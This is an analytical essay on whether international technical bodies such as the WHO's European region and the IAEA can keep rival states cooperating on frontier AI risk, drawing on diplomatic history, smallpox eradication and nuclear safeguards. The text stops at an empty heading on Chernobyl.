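# Technical bodies that span rival blocs as channels for AI safety cooperation

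## What technical bodies are and what a channel between rivals must do

A technical body is an international organisation or committee whose job is practical or scientific work, such as controlling disease or allocating radio frequencies, rather than settling political disputes. Governments need this work done even when they are in conflict, so rival states often sit in the same body and keep sending delegates after they have stopped talking about much else. In October 2026, for example, all 53 member states of the World Health Organization's (WHO) European region unanimously adopted their first common roadmap for AI in health care, according to ICT&health's *WHO-landen bereiken akkoord over routekaart voor AI in de zorg* (2026). WHO's list of the region's members includes Russia and Ukraine, which are at war, and many of the states that have imposed sanctions on Russia.

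Could bodies like this keep rivals talking about the dangers of AI when their governments are not talking directly? The rivals that matter most here are the United States and China, followed by Russia and the West. The dangers are severe harms that could come from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Somebody might use a model to build a weapon or attack a power grid. A system might fail by accident where failure would do great harm, such as in a military command network. Or people might lose control of a system that pursues goals they did not choose.

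Rivals have some shared reasons to worry about AI. In *Moving beyond competition*, a policy paper from the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge, Turobov, Coyle and Harding stress that powerful models no longer need much infrastructure, which puts them within reach of groups that answer to no government. Such a group may be hostile to both sides. An accident in one state's military system could also look like an attack to the other, and neither side gains from a system that nobody controls. But their interests only partly overlap, because each side also wants the better model, and knowing how a model fails can help a rival attack it or build its own.

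### Official talks, Track II and Track 1.5

Official talks, also called Track I, are direct negotiations between governments, such as the AI talks that the United States and China opened in 2024, let lapse and resumed in 2026.

Track II meetings bring together people from rival countries who hold no official position, such as scholars and retired officials. The American diplomat Joseph Montville helped put the term into print in 1981. Montville's *Track Two Diplomacy* describes Track II's most famous success, the Oslo Accords of 1993 between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization. A Norwegian scholar started the contacts on his own initiative, and they eventually became full official negotiations.

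Track 1.5 meetings also include serving officials who attend in a private capacity. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington, gives the example of the China–U.S. Strategic Nuclear Dynamics Dialogue, in which active government and military officials discussed nuclear weapons with think-tank experts and retired officials from 2004 to 2019.

Technical bodies do not fit neatly on this scale. Their assemblies are official. NTI counts most negotiations at international organisations as Track I, and the delegates who adopted the health roadmap in Copenhagen spoke for their governments. But expert committees do much of the work, and a laboratory scientist or company engineer may sit on them without any instructions on foreign policy. Technical bodies therefore have the standing of official talks and some of the atmosphere of Track II. This mix may explain why governments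 keep them running when they cut off other contacts, and also why governments hesitate to involve them in anything sensitive.

Practitioners of unofficial diplomacy disagree, at least in their wording, about how much official diplomacy it can replace. William Perry, a former US secretary of defence, defined Track II as a dialogue between non-officials that fills the gap in the official one, according to *Track I.5 & Track II Diplomacy*, a page by the National Committee on American Foreign Policy. Montville wrote in 1987 that Track II is in no way a substitute for official relations. The two views are compatible because unofficial talks can do only some of what official talks do. Unofficial participants can explain what their side fears, or try out an idea that no minister could float in public, but they cannot promise anything on behalf of a state.

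Even what they can do depends on someone in government listening. Jennifer Staats, an expert consulted by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), calls Track 1.5 a valuable channel when official talks break down, but says both kinds of meeting work best with some connection to formal policy. Her colleague Rosarie Tucci calls these connections "transfer" mechanisms, which can be as simple as a confidential memo to the right official.

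### The four jobs of a channel

A channel is a regular means by which rivals exchange information or agree on something. "Keeping a channel open" is vague praise, since it can describe anything from an annual dinner to a hotline. Montville reports that Susan Shirk, a former US official who founded a dialogue among China, Japan, Russia, the two Koreas and the United States in 1993, was studying several effects of unofficial talks, including changing how officials see the other side, building back channels for use in crises and prompting the creation of permanent institutions. For technical bodies, it helps to separate four jobs, each with its own test.

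| Job | What it involves | It succeeds if |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Named people from rival states meet regularly | The same people can still reach each other after official talks stop |
| Shared facts | Experts produce data or a test method together | Experts on both sides accept a result that is awkward for one of their governments |
| Common rules | States agree on a standard or an obligation | Both sides change what they do in order to follow it |
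| Warning | One side tells the other about a danger | The message reaches someone who can act on it in time |

Contact is the easiest of these to provide, and its value depends on who meets. NTI recounts that American and Soviet officials made progress towards the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty during a hike near Lake Geneva in 1967. Large meetings also let delegates do other business on the side. *Monaco calls for stronger European health cooperation at WHO meeting in Copenhagen* (Brodie, 2026) describes how Monaco's health minister used the Copenhagen session to hold separate talks with countries that had candidates for the next head of WHO. Contact can fail unnoticed when delegations change every year or when delegates read out prepared statements and go home.

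The test for shared facts is whether rivals accept results that are awkward for them, because agreement on convenient facts proves little. In AI, shared facts might come from an agreed way of measuring whether a model would help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen. The method would pass the test if a Chinese laboratory accepted a bad score for a Chinese model, or an American laboratory accepted one for an American model.

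Rules range from treaties to engineering standards little known outside their industry. Adoption is easy to see, but a state can vote for a text and then ignore it, so the test is how states behave rather than how many texts they adopt. Where a party could gain by cheating, a rule may also need verification, meaning checks by methods the parties have agreed on in advance.

Warning needs speed more than the other jobs do. A committee that meets once a year can carry an urgent message only if its members can reach each other between meetings, and the recipient must believe the message. Good contact and shared facts therefore make warnings more likely to work, but a body may provide both well for decades without ever carrying a warning.

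### The case for the technical route

The scholar David Mitrany published *A Working Peace System* in 1943, during a war that the League of Nations had failed to prevent. He doubted that governments would give up their sovereignty to a world federation, so he proposed that they pool authority one task at a time, in railways, shipping or aviation, through agencies whose form and membership would depend on the task.

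His theory, functionalism, holds that a task that crosses borders gives states a reason to cooperate even if they dislike each other. Ordinary citizens notice the benefits, and officials get used to working together. Success in one field then creates a need for cooperation in the next. For example, an agency that runs international flights soon needs common weather reports and radio signals. Eventually the states share so many services that a war between them would wreck what they all rely on.

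Peter Haas, an American political scientist, focused on people rather than agencies. In a 1992 article in *International Organization* he described epistemic communities, which are networks of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence and policy goals. He argued that governments facing a complicated problem often do not know what their own interests require, so they turn to experts. If the experts in several capitals belong to one network, their governments receive similar advice, and their policies can converge with less bargaining. Experts who work inside ministries matter most, because they bring the advice into government directly.

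Frontier AI seems to meet Haas's starting condition, since governments are uncertain about it, but whether it meets the others is less clear. Many leading experts work for competing companies, and a security ministry may well distrust an adviser who thinks like the other side's advisers.

The Bennett School paper applies a version of functionalism to AI. Turobov and colleagues argue that states need not agree on broad principles before they cooperate. Instead, states should start in five domains (agriculture, education, health care, the environment and cybersecurity) and then apply what works to harder ones. The researchers analysed 714 policy documents from 2016 to March 2024: 63 from the United Nations, 143 from the World Trade Organization, 145 from NATO and 363 from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They sorted the themes with the help of ChatGPT, reviewed them by hand and mapped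 which ones the organisations shared. They conclude that the four organisations complement each other more than they conflict, and that countries could use the organisations' existing frameworks regardless of wider tensions.

This is weaker support for cooperation between rivals than it may appear, because NATO and the OECD supply 508 of the 714 documents (71 percent), and neither China nor Russia belongs to either organisation. The overlap in themes is therefore largely among Western institutions. The clearest example is cybersecurity, where part of the evidence is NATO's decision that a cyberattack can trigger its mutual defence clause, which is cooperation against a rival. Starting with easier domains may still be good advice, but the documents do not show that success in farming or hospitals spreads to harder subjects. That claim comes from Mitrany's theory and can be tested only against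 actual cases.

### The case against

Mitrany's critics doubted from early on that technical work could be kept apart from politics. Ernst Haas, Peter's father, studied the International Labour Organization in *Beyond the Nation-State* (1964) and found the line between technical and political tasks much less firm than Mitrany supposed. In 1975 the United States gave notice that it would leave the organisation, complaining among other things of politicisation. It left in 1977 and returned in 1980.

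Politicisation is the use of a technical body for a dispute outside its mandate, such as to condemn or exclude a member. Exclusion ends contact, while a vote of condemnation may leave the expert committees working much as before. Accusations of politicisation are easy to make but hard to judge, because the limits of a mandate are rarely clear. A government whose hospitals are being shelled can fairly argue that a motion condemning the shelling is a health matter, but the government doing the shelling will call it politicisation. A Chinese complaint about American export controls on AI chips would raise a similar problem in almost any technical forum.

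*Reclaiming 'Health Sovereignty'* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports a remark that Ilona Kickbusch, founder of the Global Health Centre in Geneva, made at a conference on 2 October 2026. She said that global health had moved from cooperation to "high politics" and that states at the UN General Assembly increasingly vote instead of looking for consensus. The unanimous decision in Copenhagen came less than four weeks later. It need not contradict her remark, since a plan for AI in hospitals threatens no member's standing.

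A deeper objection is that cooperation in technical bodies may be a result of improving relations between rivals, not a cause. John Mearsheimer, an American realist scholar, argued in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power and have little effect of their own on what states do. Experience with unofficial talks gives this some support. A Princeton University report on US-backed Track II work judged it less useful where the parties do not think it in their interest to negotiate and outside powers have a stake in the conflict continuing, as in Syria, Lebanon and Bahrain. If the same is true of technical bodies, they will be weakest when rivals most need them.

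Even a technical body that works well may do some harm by crowding out dangerous subjects with easy ones. Diplomats have limited time, and a minister who can point to an agreement on AI in farming feels less pressure to seek one on AI in weapons. Bodies that decide by consensus also tend to favour subjects nobody objects to. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, argues that states may keep most of their treaties because most require little more than states would have done anyway. Unanimous agreements may likewise require little of states. The 53 states that agreed on the health roadmap had unanimously adopted their general work programme a year earlier, according to WHO's *Second European Programme of Work 2026–2030 (EPW2)*. A functionalist can reply that easy work takes little effort and keeps people acquainted.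 That is true, but the argument needs an example of those relationships later helping with something hard.

### What evidence would favour each side

Timing is probably the most useful evidence. If a body began or continued work on a difficult subject while its members' governments were at their most hostile, good relations cannot explain the work. If its activity rose and fell with relations between those governments, that supports the sceptics' view that such bodies depend on good relations. Some cases fit both explanations. The Chinese–American nuclear dialogue lasted fifteen years, through several quarrels, and stopped in 2019 during a trade war, though the date alone does not prove that politics ended it.

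Haas's view would gain support if a test method or definition first appeared among experts and then, years later, in an agreement between governments. It would lose support if leaders had settled the matter first and then sent the experts to fill in the details. Mitrany and the Bennett School would gain support if the same body or the same people moved from easy subjects to harder ones. Even if its meetings are friendly, a body that has discussed only harmless subjects for twenty years is evidence for the critics.

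The available cases are a biased sample because people tend to write about the dialogues that led somewhere. Nearly every account of Track II mentions Oslo, but few mention the many meetings that changed nothing. *Track 2 Dialogues* (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar, 2023), a review of the evidence written for USIP, offers a contingency model, a guide to which form of dialogue might help in particular circumstances. That is a more modest and more testable claim than saying that dialogue works.

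The four jobs also leave different amounts of evidence. Rules produce documents, and contact at least produces lists of participants. A warning that prevented an accident may be remembered only by two people who had good reasons to keep quiet about it. The written record therefore probably makes technical bodies look better at making rules, and worse at conveying warnings, than they were.

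## The World Health Organization and its European region

Advocates of cooperation through technical bodies usually start with the campaign that eradicated smallpox. It ran through WHO during the Vietnam War and combined American staff and money with Soviet vaccine. Yet the Soviet Union had earlier spent about seven years outside WHO, and the United States left in January 2026. Russia and Ukraine both remain members of WHO's European region. Since 2022, the region's member states have condemned Russia, closed an office in Moscow and agreed on a plan for AI in health care.

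### How WHO is built

Governments founded WHO in 1948 as the health agency of the United Nations, with its headquarters in Geneva. Its member states meet each May in the World Health Assembly, where every state has one vote. The Assembly chooses the Director-General and approves the budget. It can also adopt conventions, which bind the states that ratify them, and regulations, which bind every member that does not opt out in time. It has rarely used these powers, and most of what it passes is advice.

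WHO divides the world into six regions: Africa, the Americas, South-East Asia, Europe, the Eastern Mediterranean and the Western Pacific. Each has its own office, director and committee of member states, so the division determines which rivals meet at regional level. The European region includes Russia, Ukraine, Israel and the five Central Asian republics. China belongs to the Western Pacific, and the United States belonged to the Americas. The European committee can therefore show how Russia and the West behave towards each other, but not how the United States and China do. American and Chinese delegates met in WHO's global bodies and in the Western Pacific committee, where the United States took part because of its Pacific territories, such as Guam.

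The committee normally meets once a year, though any eight members can call for a special session, according to WHO/Europe's *Third special session of the WHO Regional Committee for Europe (RCSS3)* (2023). It held one in 1954 to set up the regional office, and the next two, in 2022 and 2023, concerned the war in Ukraine.

### The Soviet walkout and return

In February 1949, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, the Soviet Union told WHO it was leaving, as did Ukraine and Belarus, which had their own UN seats. Moscow complained about the organisation's cost and the quality of its work. Eastern European governments also complained that American export licensing kept them from buying equipment to make penicillin. By the end of 1950, six of Moscow's allies had followed.

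WHO's constitution has no clause on leaving, so Brock Chisholm, the Canadian psychiatrist who served as the first Director-General, refused to accept the withdrawals. WHO listed the absent states as inactive members, a legal fiction that later made it easy for them to return. After Stalin died in 1953, the Soviet government began to take more interest in UN agencies, and in 1956 the Assembly let the absent states resume their seats if they paid a token share of the dues they had missed.

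The timing supports the sceptics, because contact through WHO stopped when East–West relations were at their worst and resumed when they improved. The communist states' absence from WHO also did harm in 1952, when China and North Korea accused the United States of spreading disease in the Korean War with infected insects. The United Nations passed on an offer of WHO help against the reported epidemics, but the communist side turned it down. With none of their own people inside WHO, the accusers had little reason to treat it as neutral.

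### How smallpox ended

In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed to the Assembly that WHO eradicate smallpox worldwide. The Soviet Union had eliminated the disease at home in the 1930s, but travellers kept bringing it back from Asia. The Assembly accepted the plan in 1959, and Moscow promised 25 million doses of vaccine a year. Little else followed for some time because WHO and the United States were funding a campaign against malaria.

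The smallpox campaign became serious in the mid-1960s. In 1965, President Lyndon Johnson's government decided to pay for vaccination against smallpox and measles in about twenty countries of West and Central Africa. A year later the Assembly approved a special budget of $2.4 million a year for worldwide eradication, by a margin of two votes. Marcolino Candau, the Brazilian Director-General, wanted an American to run it. Donald Henderson, the American epidemiologist who got the job, later said that Candau expected the campaign to fail and wanted the United States to take the blame.

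Smallpox was then infecting at least ten million people a year and was endemic in 31 countries. Soviet factories supplied well over a billion doses of vaccine over the two decades, much of it to India, while the United States sent many of the field epidemiologists. Freeze-drying kept the vaccine stable in the heat, and a new forked needle needed only a quarter of the usual dose. When William Foege, an American doctor in eastern Nigeria, ran short of vaccine, he used what he had only around each new case, and the outbreak stopped. Finding cases and vaccinating the people around them gradually replaced mass vaccination as the main method.

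WHO used international commissions to verify that smallpox was gone instead of relying on governments' reports. The commissions visited countries where the disease had been endemic, at least two years after the last known case, and examined records and looked for hidden infections. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. A global commission with American, Soviet and Chinese members certified eradication in December 1979, and the World Health Assembly declared it in May 1980.

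Much of this success was due to the characteristics of the disease. Smallpox has no animal host and leaves visible scars, so inspectors could check claims that it had been eliminated. Both superpowers were free of it and were paying to keep it out, so each had a selfish reason to end it abroad. They could also combine their contributions without letting each other into sensitive laboratories or sharing knowledge they would have preferred to keep.

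The campaign also comes close to meeting the test for shared facts, because Moscow had to accept that some Soviet vaccine was too weak. When WHO began checking vaccine in 1967, only about one batch in ten met its standard, and WHO arranged for laboratories in Canada and the Netherlands to test samples from then on. By his own account, Henderson took the problem to Moscow himself, against the advice of colleagues who did not want to embarrass a large donor, and the quality improved.

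The timing is mixed evidence on whether the cooperation depended on good relations between the governments. Zhdanov made his proposal during a thaw, soon after the Soviet return, and the campaign took off only when Washington decided for its own reasons to fund it. But the campaign then continued through the war in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, which good relations cannot explain.

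### Outbreaks that governments hid

In 1971, while Soviet officials were supplying vaccine, smallpox broke out in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea in Soviet Kazakhstan. Ten people fell ill and three died. Soviet authorities contained the outbreak but did not report it to WHO, which had no means of discovering an outbreak that a closed state wanted to hide. American researchers made it public in 2002 and argued that it had probably started with a weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea. Other specialists think it could have had a natural origin.

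In 1970 WHO published a report by a group of consultants on the effects of chemical and biological weapons, including estimates of how many people an attack on a city could kill. Two years later governments opened the Biological Weapons Convention for signature. This roughly fits Peter Haas's theory that experts agree first and governments later, although the Convention also owed a good deal to President Richard Nixon's decision in 1969 to end the American biological weapons programme. Shared facts helped produce the Convention, but it had no verification system, and the Soviet Union broke it by enlarging its secret programme after signing.

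The Assembly later tried to make warning a legal duty through the International Health Regulations, as revised in 2005. Every state must keep an office that WHO can reach at any hour, and must report a potential international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. Of WHO's functions, this is the closest to a hotline. Its hardest test came on 31 December 2019, when WHO's office in China learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases from a public notice by the Wuhan health authorities. WHO asked Beijing for details on 1 January and received a reply on 3 January. WHO's leaders publicly praised China's openness, but in recordings obtained by the Associated Press, WHO officials complained privately that they could not get data.

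WHO now relies heavily on software that scans public sources, which does not depend on governments volunteering information. Batyr Berdyklychev, WHO's representative in Russia, described this use of AI in November 2026, according to RIA Novosti's *В ВОЗ рассказали о роли ИИ в раннем обнаружении вспышек инфекций* (2026). He said that the difficulty in an outbreak is usually too much information, and that AI can search material in many languages around the clock for signals that specialists should examine. An AI accident would be harder to detect this way than an outbreak, which shows up in hospitals and newspapers, because a dangerous result in a company's laboratory might leave no public trace.

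### The war in Ukraine

On 10 May 2022, the region's states voted 43 to 3, with 2 abstentions, to condemn Russia's military aggression against Ukraine, including attacks on health facilities, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO European Member States Denounce Russia Over Ukraine Invasion*. Russia, Belarus and Tajikistan voted against. Armenia and Kazakhstan abstained, and Serbia and Azerbaijan stayed away. Hungary co-sponsored the resolution despite its government's sympathy for Russia, and Switzerland set aside its usual neutrality to vote for it. The committee had to hold a roll-call vote, which WHO bodies do only when consensus fails.

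Andrey Plutnitskiy, Russia's deputy health minister, said that the resolution was aimed at destroying cooperation on health in the region. He also argued that the war's effect on grain deliveries lay outside WHO's mandate. The charge of politicisation is weak as it applies to hospitals, because WHO had by then confirmed some 200 attacks on health facilities, and such attacks are central to its mandate. Health Policy Watch also reports that Ukraine's delegate answered Plutnitskiy in Russian and invited him to visit a hospital that was treating wounded Russian soldiers, an exchange that few other forums could have hosted that spring.

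In the same resolution the states asked WHO to consider moving its European office for noncommunicable diseases, such as cancer and heart disease, out of Moscow. A year later, thirty of them pressed for a decision. On 15 May 2023 the committee voted to close the office, after rejecting a Russian proposal for an inquiry and a Tajik proposal to move it to Dushanbe (Ravelo, 2023, *WHO to shut noncommunicable disease office in Moscow over Ukraine war*). Oleg Salagay, another Russian deputy minister, had written that the thirty states' concerns had nothing to do with the office. His objection is stronger than Plutnitskiy's. The office compiled statistics on childhood obesity and cancer, and moving it protected no Ukrainian hospital, so the states were using a technical office to penalise its host.

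The office closed on 24 November 2023 and all its functions were transferred to Copenhagen, according to WHO/Europe's *WHO European Office for the Prevention and Control of Noncommunicable Diseases*. The international staff had already moved there. Ravelo reports that six locally hired employees were losing their jobs, and that Robb Butler, executive director of the regional office, said his office had the money to continue the work. So Russia lost the office, some prestige and daily working contacts, but the disease programme continued.

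Russia also kept its membership and its vote. The Assembly can suspend a member's voting rights in exceptional circumstances, as it did to apartheid South Africa in 1964, but the European states did not press for this. WHO still has a representative in Russia. Its contacts there extend to AI, according to Anastasia Rakova, a deputy mayor of Moscow. She said that WHO experts meeting a city delegation in Geneva had suggested bringing Moscow's centre for diagnostics and telemedicine into an international research consortium. Rakova is a politician promoting her city, and her account, in Moskva News Agency's *Ракова*, gives only one side of the meeting.

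The region's committee worked fairly well as a means of contact. Rival governments punished each other there and still met the following year. The condemnation did not lead to a second walkout, as it might have in 1949. Russia may have stayed partly because it had more to lose from leaving. The Council of Europe had expelled it in March 2022, and WHO membership is among the few European affiliations it still has.

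### The American exit

President Donald Trump ordered the United States out of WHO on 20 January 2025, citing its handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform, the influence of other member states and the size of American payments. When the United States joined in 1948, Congress set the condition that the country could leave with one year's notice, after paying its dues for the current year. The notice expired on 22 January 2026, and Washington declared the exit complete. The United States has left in practice, but lawyers can argue over whether it met this condition, because about $260 million in dues was still outstanding.

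WHO lost its largest contributor, which had provided about $1.3 billion in 2022 and 2023. It also lost the American officials who had worked in its offices and on its committees. The effects reach Europe too. Brodie reports that Monaco's health minister, speaking in Copenhagen in October 2026, stressed the need to protect WHO's core responsibilities at a time of financial pressure.

For talks between rivals, the loss of shared membership matters more than the lost funding. American and Chinese officials both had a right to seats in the Assembly and the Western Pacific committee, and the United States lost that right when it left. It left partly because of the dispute over the failure of warning in Wuhan.

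Some connections remain. The United States and China both belong to the G20, a group of large economies whose health ministers have met since 2017. The Pan American Health Organization, which also serves as WHO's office for the Americas, has its own founding treaty, so the United States did not automatically leave it by leaving WHO. California joined WHO's outbreak response network within days of the federal exit. Experts can also serve as individuals. WHO/Europe's list of AI advisers includes Cansu Canca, a philosopher at Northeastern University in Boston. Neither a state nor an individual adviser can speak for the American government.

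China remains a WHO member and an active host. WHO and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, convene a Global Initiative on AI for Health. Its third annual meeting took place in Hangzhou in September 2026, with more than 700 participants from 41 countries, according to WebWire's *Advancing AI for health* (2026).

### What the European states agreed on AI

The European region's AI work began with a survey of how its states use and govern AI in health care, and 50 of the 53 responded. The results appear in *Leveraging artificial intelligence for better health in Europe*, a presentation by David Novillo Ortiz, who heads the regional office's work on data and AI. The figures in the table below come from that presentation.

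| What the states reported | States | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An AI strategy specific to health | 4 of 50 | 8% |
| A general AI strategy covering several sectors | 33 of 50 | 66% |
| AI-assisted diagnostics, including pilots and informal use | 32 of 50 | 64% |
| AI-assisted diagnostics as established practice | 15 of 50 | 30% |
| Liability standards for AI in health | 4 of 50 | 8% |
| Legal requirements for generative AI in health | 3 of 50 | 6% |
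| Required risk management over a product's life, including cybersecurity | 14 of 50 | 28% |
| No ethical guidelines on AI | 19 of 50 | 38% |

In *Govern AI in health before the gaps become irreversible*, Hans Kluge (2026), WHO's regional director, bases his case on the gap between use and governance. He reports that nearly two-thirds of countries are already using AI in diagnostics, but only 8 percent have a strategy for AI in health. This contrast is real but somewhat overstated, because fewer than half of the countries using AI in diagnostics reported established use, and the rest were running pilots or using it informally. Two-thirds of all the countries also have a general AI strategy, which may cover hospitals.

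States supplied these answers about themselves, and the headline figures do not single out any government. That probably helped to get 50 replies, but the survey was not a hard test of whether states could agree on facts, because no ministry had to accept a finding it disliked about its own country.

The regional office then set up a working group. In November 2025 it asked each member state for two nominees, one with technical knowledge of digital health or AI and one with policy experience. WHO/Europe's *Establishing a Member State working group on digital health and artificial intelligence* (2025) sets out the schedule: a first online meeting in February 2026, comments on drafts until May, formal consultation in June and submission to the regional committee in October. The working languages were English and Russian. The group gives named experts from mutually hostile states a reason to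 read the same drafts for several months. The contact is limited, though, because online meetings leave little room for private conversation.

The result was the Roadmap for action on AI in health, which runs from 2026 to 2033. The region's states approved it together with a strategy on healthy ageing, according to Cyprus News Agency's *Υγιής γήρανση-οδικός χάρτης για ΤΝ στη Σύνοδο Επιτροπής ΠΟΥ Ευρώπης* (2026). Novillo Ortiz lists four strategic areas:

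- governance and strategic leadership
- ethical, regulatory and legal frameworks
- data and digital infrastructure
- capacity building, implementation and learning

The states also endorsed a vision of AI "safely integrated into health systems", with trained staff and trustworthy data. A regional committee cannot make binding law, so each government decides how much of this to carry out.

Russia joined the unanimous vote that ICT&health reported. A state can join a consensus and still enter a reservation in the record, but Brodie's account of the session mentions no dispute over AI. This is a marked change from the 2022 roll-call vote, mostly because neither Russia nor Poland loses anything by agreeing that doctors need training in AI.

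The survey found that four states have liability standards and twelve offer health professionals some on-the-job AI training. WHO can use these figures as a baseline for checking whether states act on the roadmap. If the numbers are much the same in 2030, the unanimous vote will have had little effect.

### From hospital AI to severe risk

The same committee might be able to move on to the dangers of frontier AI, and health has advantages as an entry point. Health officials already know each other, the benefits are visible, and people can discuss how to test a diagnostic program without revealing military secrets. Some of the habits they develop, such as reporting failures and monitoring products after release, would also be useful for more dangerous systems.

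However, hospital AI and severe AI risk are different kinds of problem. If a Portuguese hospital buys a biased diagnostic tool, the harm falls on Portuguese patients, and Portugal can fix it on its own. States cooperate on such problems to save effort. Misuse of a powerful model, or loss of control over one, could hurt people in countries that had no say in building it, so each side would need the other to restrain itself, which is much harder to ask for. The companies that build the most capable models are also mostly American and Chinese, and neither country is in the European region. Neither the vision nor the four strategic areas of the roadmap refer to frontier AI or to biological misuse.

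WHO's expertise overlaps with severe AI risk on biological misuse. A model that helped an untrained person make a pathogen would be a matter for WHO, which ran the smallpox eradication campaign. Its 2024 guidance on laboratory biosecurity includes advice on reducing risks from AI. Its advisory committee on smallpox research, which oversees work on the last official stocks of the virus, in Atlanta and in the Russian town of Koltsovo, has already dealt with a comparable surprise. In 2016 the committee learned that a Canadian team led by David Evans had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA. This gave experts from rival states an early warning that a determined laboratory might recreate smallpox.

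But biology is also the part of health that governments are least willing to treat as neutral. In March 2022 Russia accused the United States of running military biological laboratories in Ukraine. It raised the charge at the UN Security Council and at a meeting of the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention, where most governments did not accept it. Seventy years earlier, the accusations over Korea had ended with WHO's help being refused. Health ministries can agree on AI in hospitals because it does not raise suspicions of weapons work. A proposal to test whether models can help make pathogens would raise them immediately, and would probably pass from health ministries to security ministries.

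In 2027 the World Health Assembly is due to consider a global strategy on digital health for 2028 to 2033, which the Director-General is preparing, according to WHO's *Harmonization of regulatory approaches, governance and standards for data, digital health* (2026). Members could add a clause on biological misuse, which China and Russia could both support. The United States, where much of the relevant testing takes place, would have no vote.

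## The International Atomic Energy Agency

The United States has left WHO, but it still sits with Russia and China on the 35-member Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. The agency has brought rival powers together to discuss a dangerous technology since 1957. It also inspects nuclear plants around the world, which is why people who worry about advanced AI often call for an "IAEA for AI".

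### Promoter and inspector

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the agency to the United Nations in his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953. Governments approved its statute on 23 October 1956, the day the Hungarian uprising against Soviet control began. The statute requires the agency to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear technology and to ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its help for military purposes. Its staff therefore train radiotherapists and write safety standards as well as inspect plants. Critics see a conflict of interest in both promoting and policing an industry, but many poorer members joined for the promotion.

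The inspections and accounting by which the agency checks that states have not diverted nuclear material to weapons are called safeguards. A state starts by declaring what material it holds and where, and by handing over the design of each facility. Iran has declared 22 facilities and one smaller location, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Operators then keep accounts for each area of a plant, and from time to time they measure what is there:

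material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 1,000 kg of nuclear material, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg, so it should hold 1,050 kg. If the measurement finds 1,047 kg, inspectors must decide whether ordinary measurement error explains the missing 3 kg. They judge the danger by the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb: 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The method is harder to apply at large plants, because a 1 percent measurement error at a plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year comes to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

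The agency uses seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between inspectors' visits. If a seal on a container is broken, inspectors have to measure the contents again. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, checked more than 24,000 seals and ran nearly 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). If the record from seals and cameras is interrupted, the agency loses what it calls continuity of knowledge, which can take a long time to rebuild.

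Inspectors' findings go to the Director General, who reports to the Board. If the Board finds that a state has broken its agreement, the statute obliges the Board to tell all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The agency can do little more than withdraw its own help. Sanctions are up to the Security Council, where five states have a veto.

The agency's right to inspect comes from treaties and its statute, and its expertise alone would not give it access. The most important treaty is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Iraq was a party to the treaty, but after the Gulf War of 1991 inspectors discovered that it had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they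 had been visiting regularly. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places, but only in states that accept it.

The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including the United States, Russia and China, have no duty to accept inspection. They have volunteered some civilian sites, and the agency visits a few of them. American and Soviet inspectors eventually visited each other's missile bases, but under bilateral treaties. Rival powers have mostly used the IAEA to check on other countries, not on each other.

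From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the agency worked out how inspectors could verify surplus weapons material without learning the weapons' design. An "information barrier" hid the instruments' readings and showed only whether an item passed or failed. Engineers built prototypes, but the two governments never put the system into use.

### Safeguards in the Cold War

The Soviet Union did not support inspections at first. David Fischer, an early official of the agency, recounts in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997) that in the 1950s Soviet delegates sided with India, which resented safeguards as interference. The Soviet Union changed course in 1963. By then it had fallen out with China, whose bomb programme it had helped, and it feared that West Germany would get the bomb next. The United States also wanted to limit the number of nuclear states.

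In August 1967 the US and Soviet governments submitted identical drafts of the NPT in Geneva, a few months after their officials had made progress on a lakeside hike. The drafts left the article on safeguards blank. Western European countries already had a joint inspectorate, Euratom, and the Soviet Union refused to let them inspect themselves. The two sides settled on wording that allowed the Europeans to negotiate with the IAEA as a group. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968, and seven weeks later Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia. The US Senate delayed its vote but approved the treaty in March 1969. A committee in Vienna then took less than a year to write the standard safeguards agreement, which is still in use.

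The IAEA's safeguards are a stronger case of common rules than anything at WHO, because they led dozens of states to open their nuclear plants to inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on them during the Vietnam War, so good relations cannot explain the agreement. But the case gives little support to Peter Haas's theory that expert communities shape what governments want, because the superpowers had decided what they wanted before the experts in Vienna filled in the details. The seismologists who worked on monitoring a nuclear test ban are a better example of experts moving ahead of governments.

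The agency had its own crisis of politicisation. In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor under IAEA safeguards. In September 1982 the General Conference, the yearly meeting of all members, rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials by a majority of two votes. The American delegation walked out, and the United States suspended its participation while it considered whether to leave the agency. It returned in February 1983, after Hans Blix, the Swedish Director General, confirmed that Israel was still a full member. The absence lasted five months, compared with seven years for the Soviet Union at WHO. Staying away hurt American interests because no other body could inspect reactors around the world.

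Around the same time, American and Soviet officials began meeting about twice a year to discuss non-proliferation. They kept meeting through the worst years of the 1980s, when arms control talks broke down. Their shared work in Vienna gave them much to discuss.

### Chernobyl

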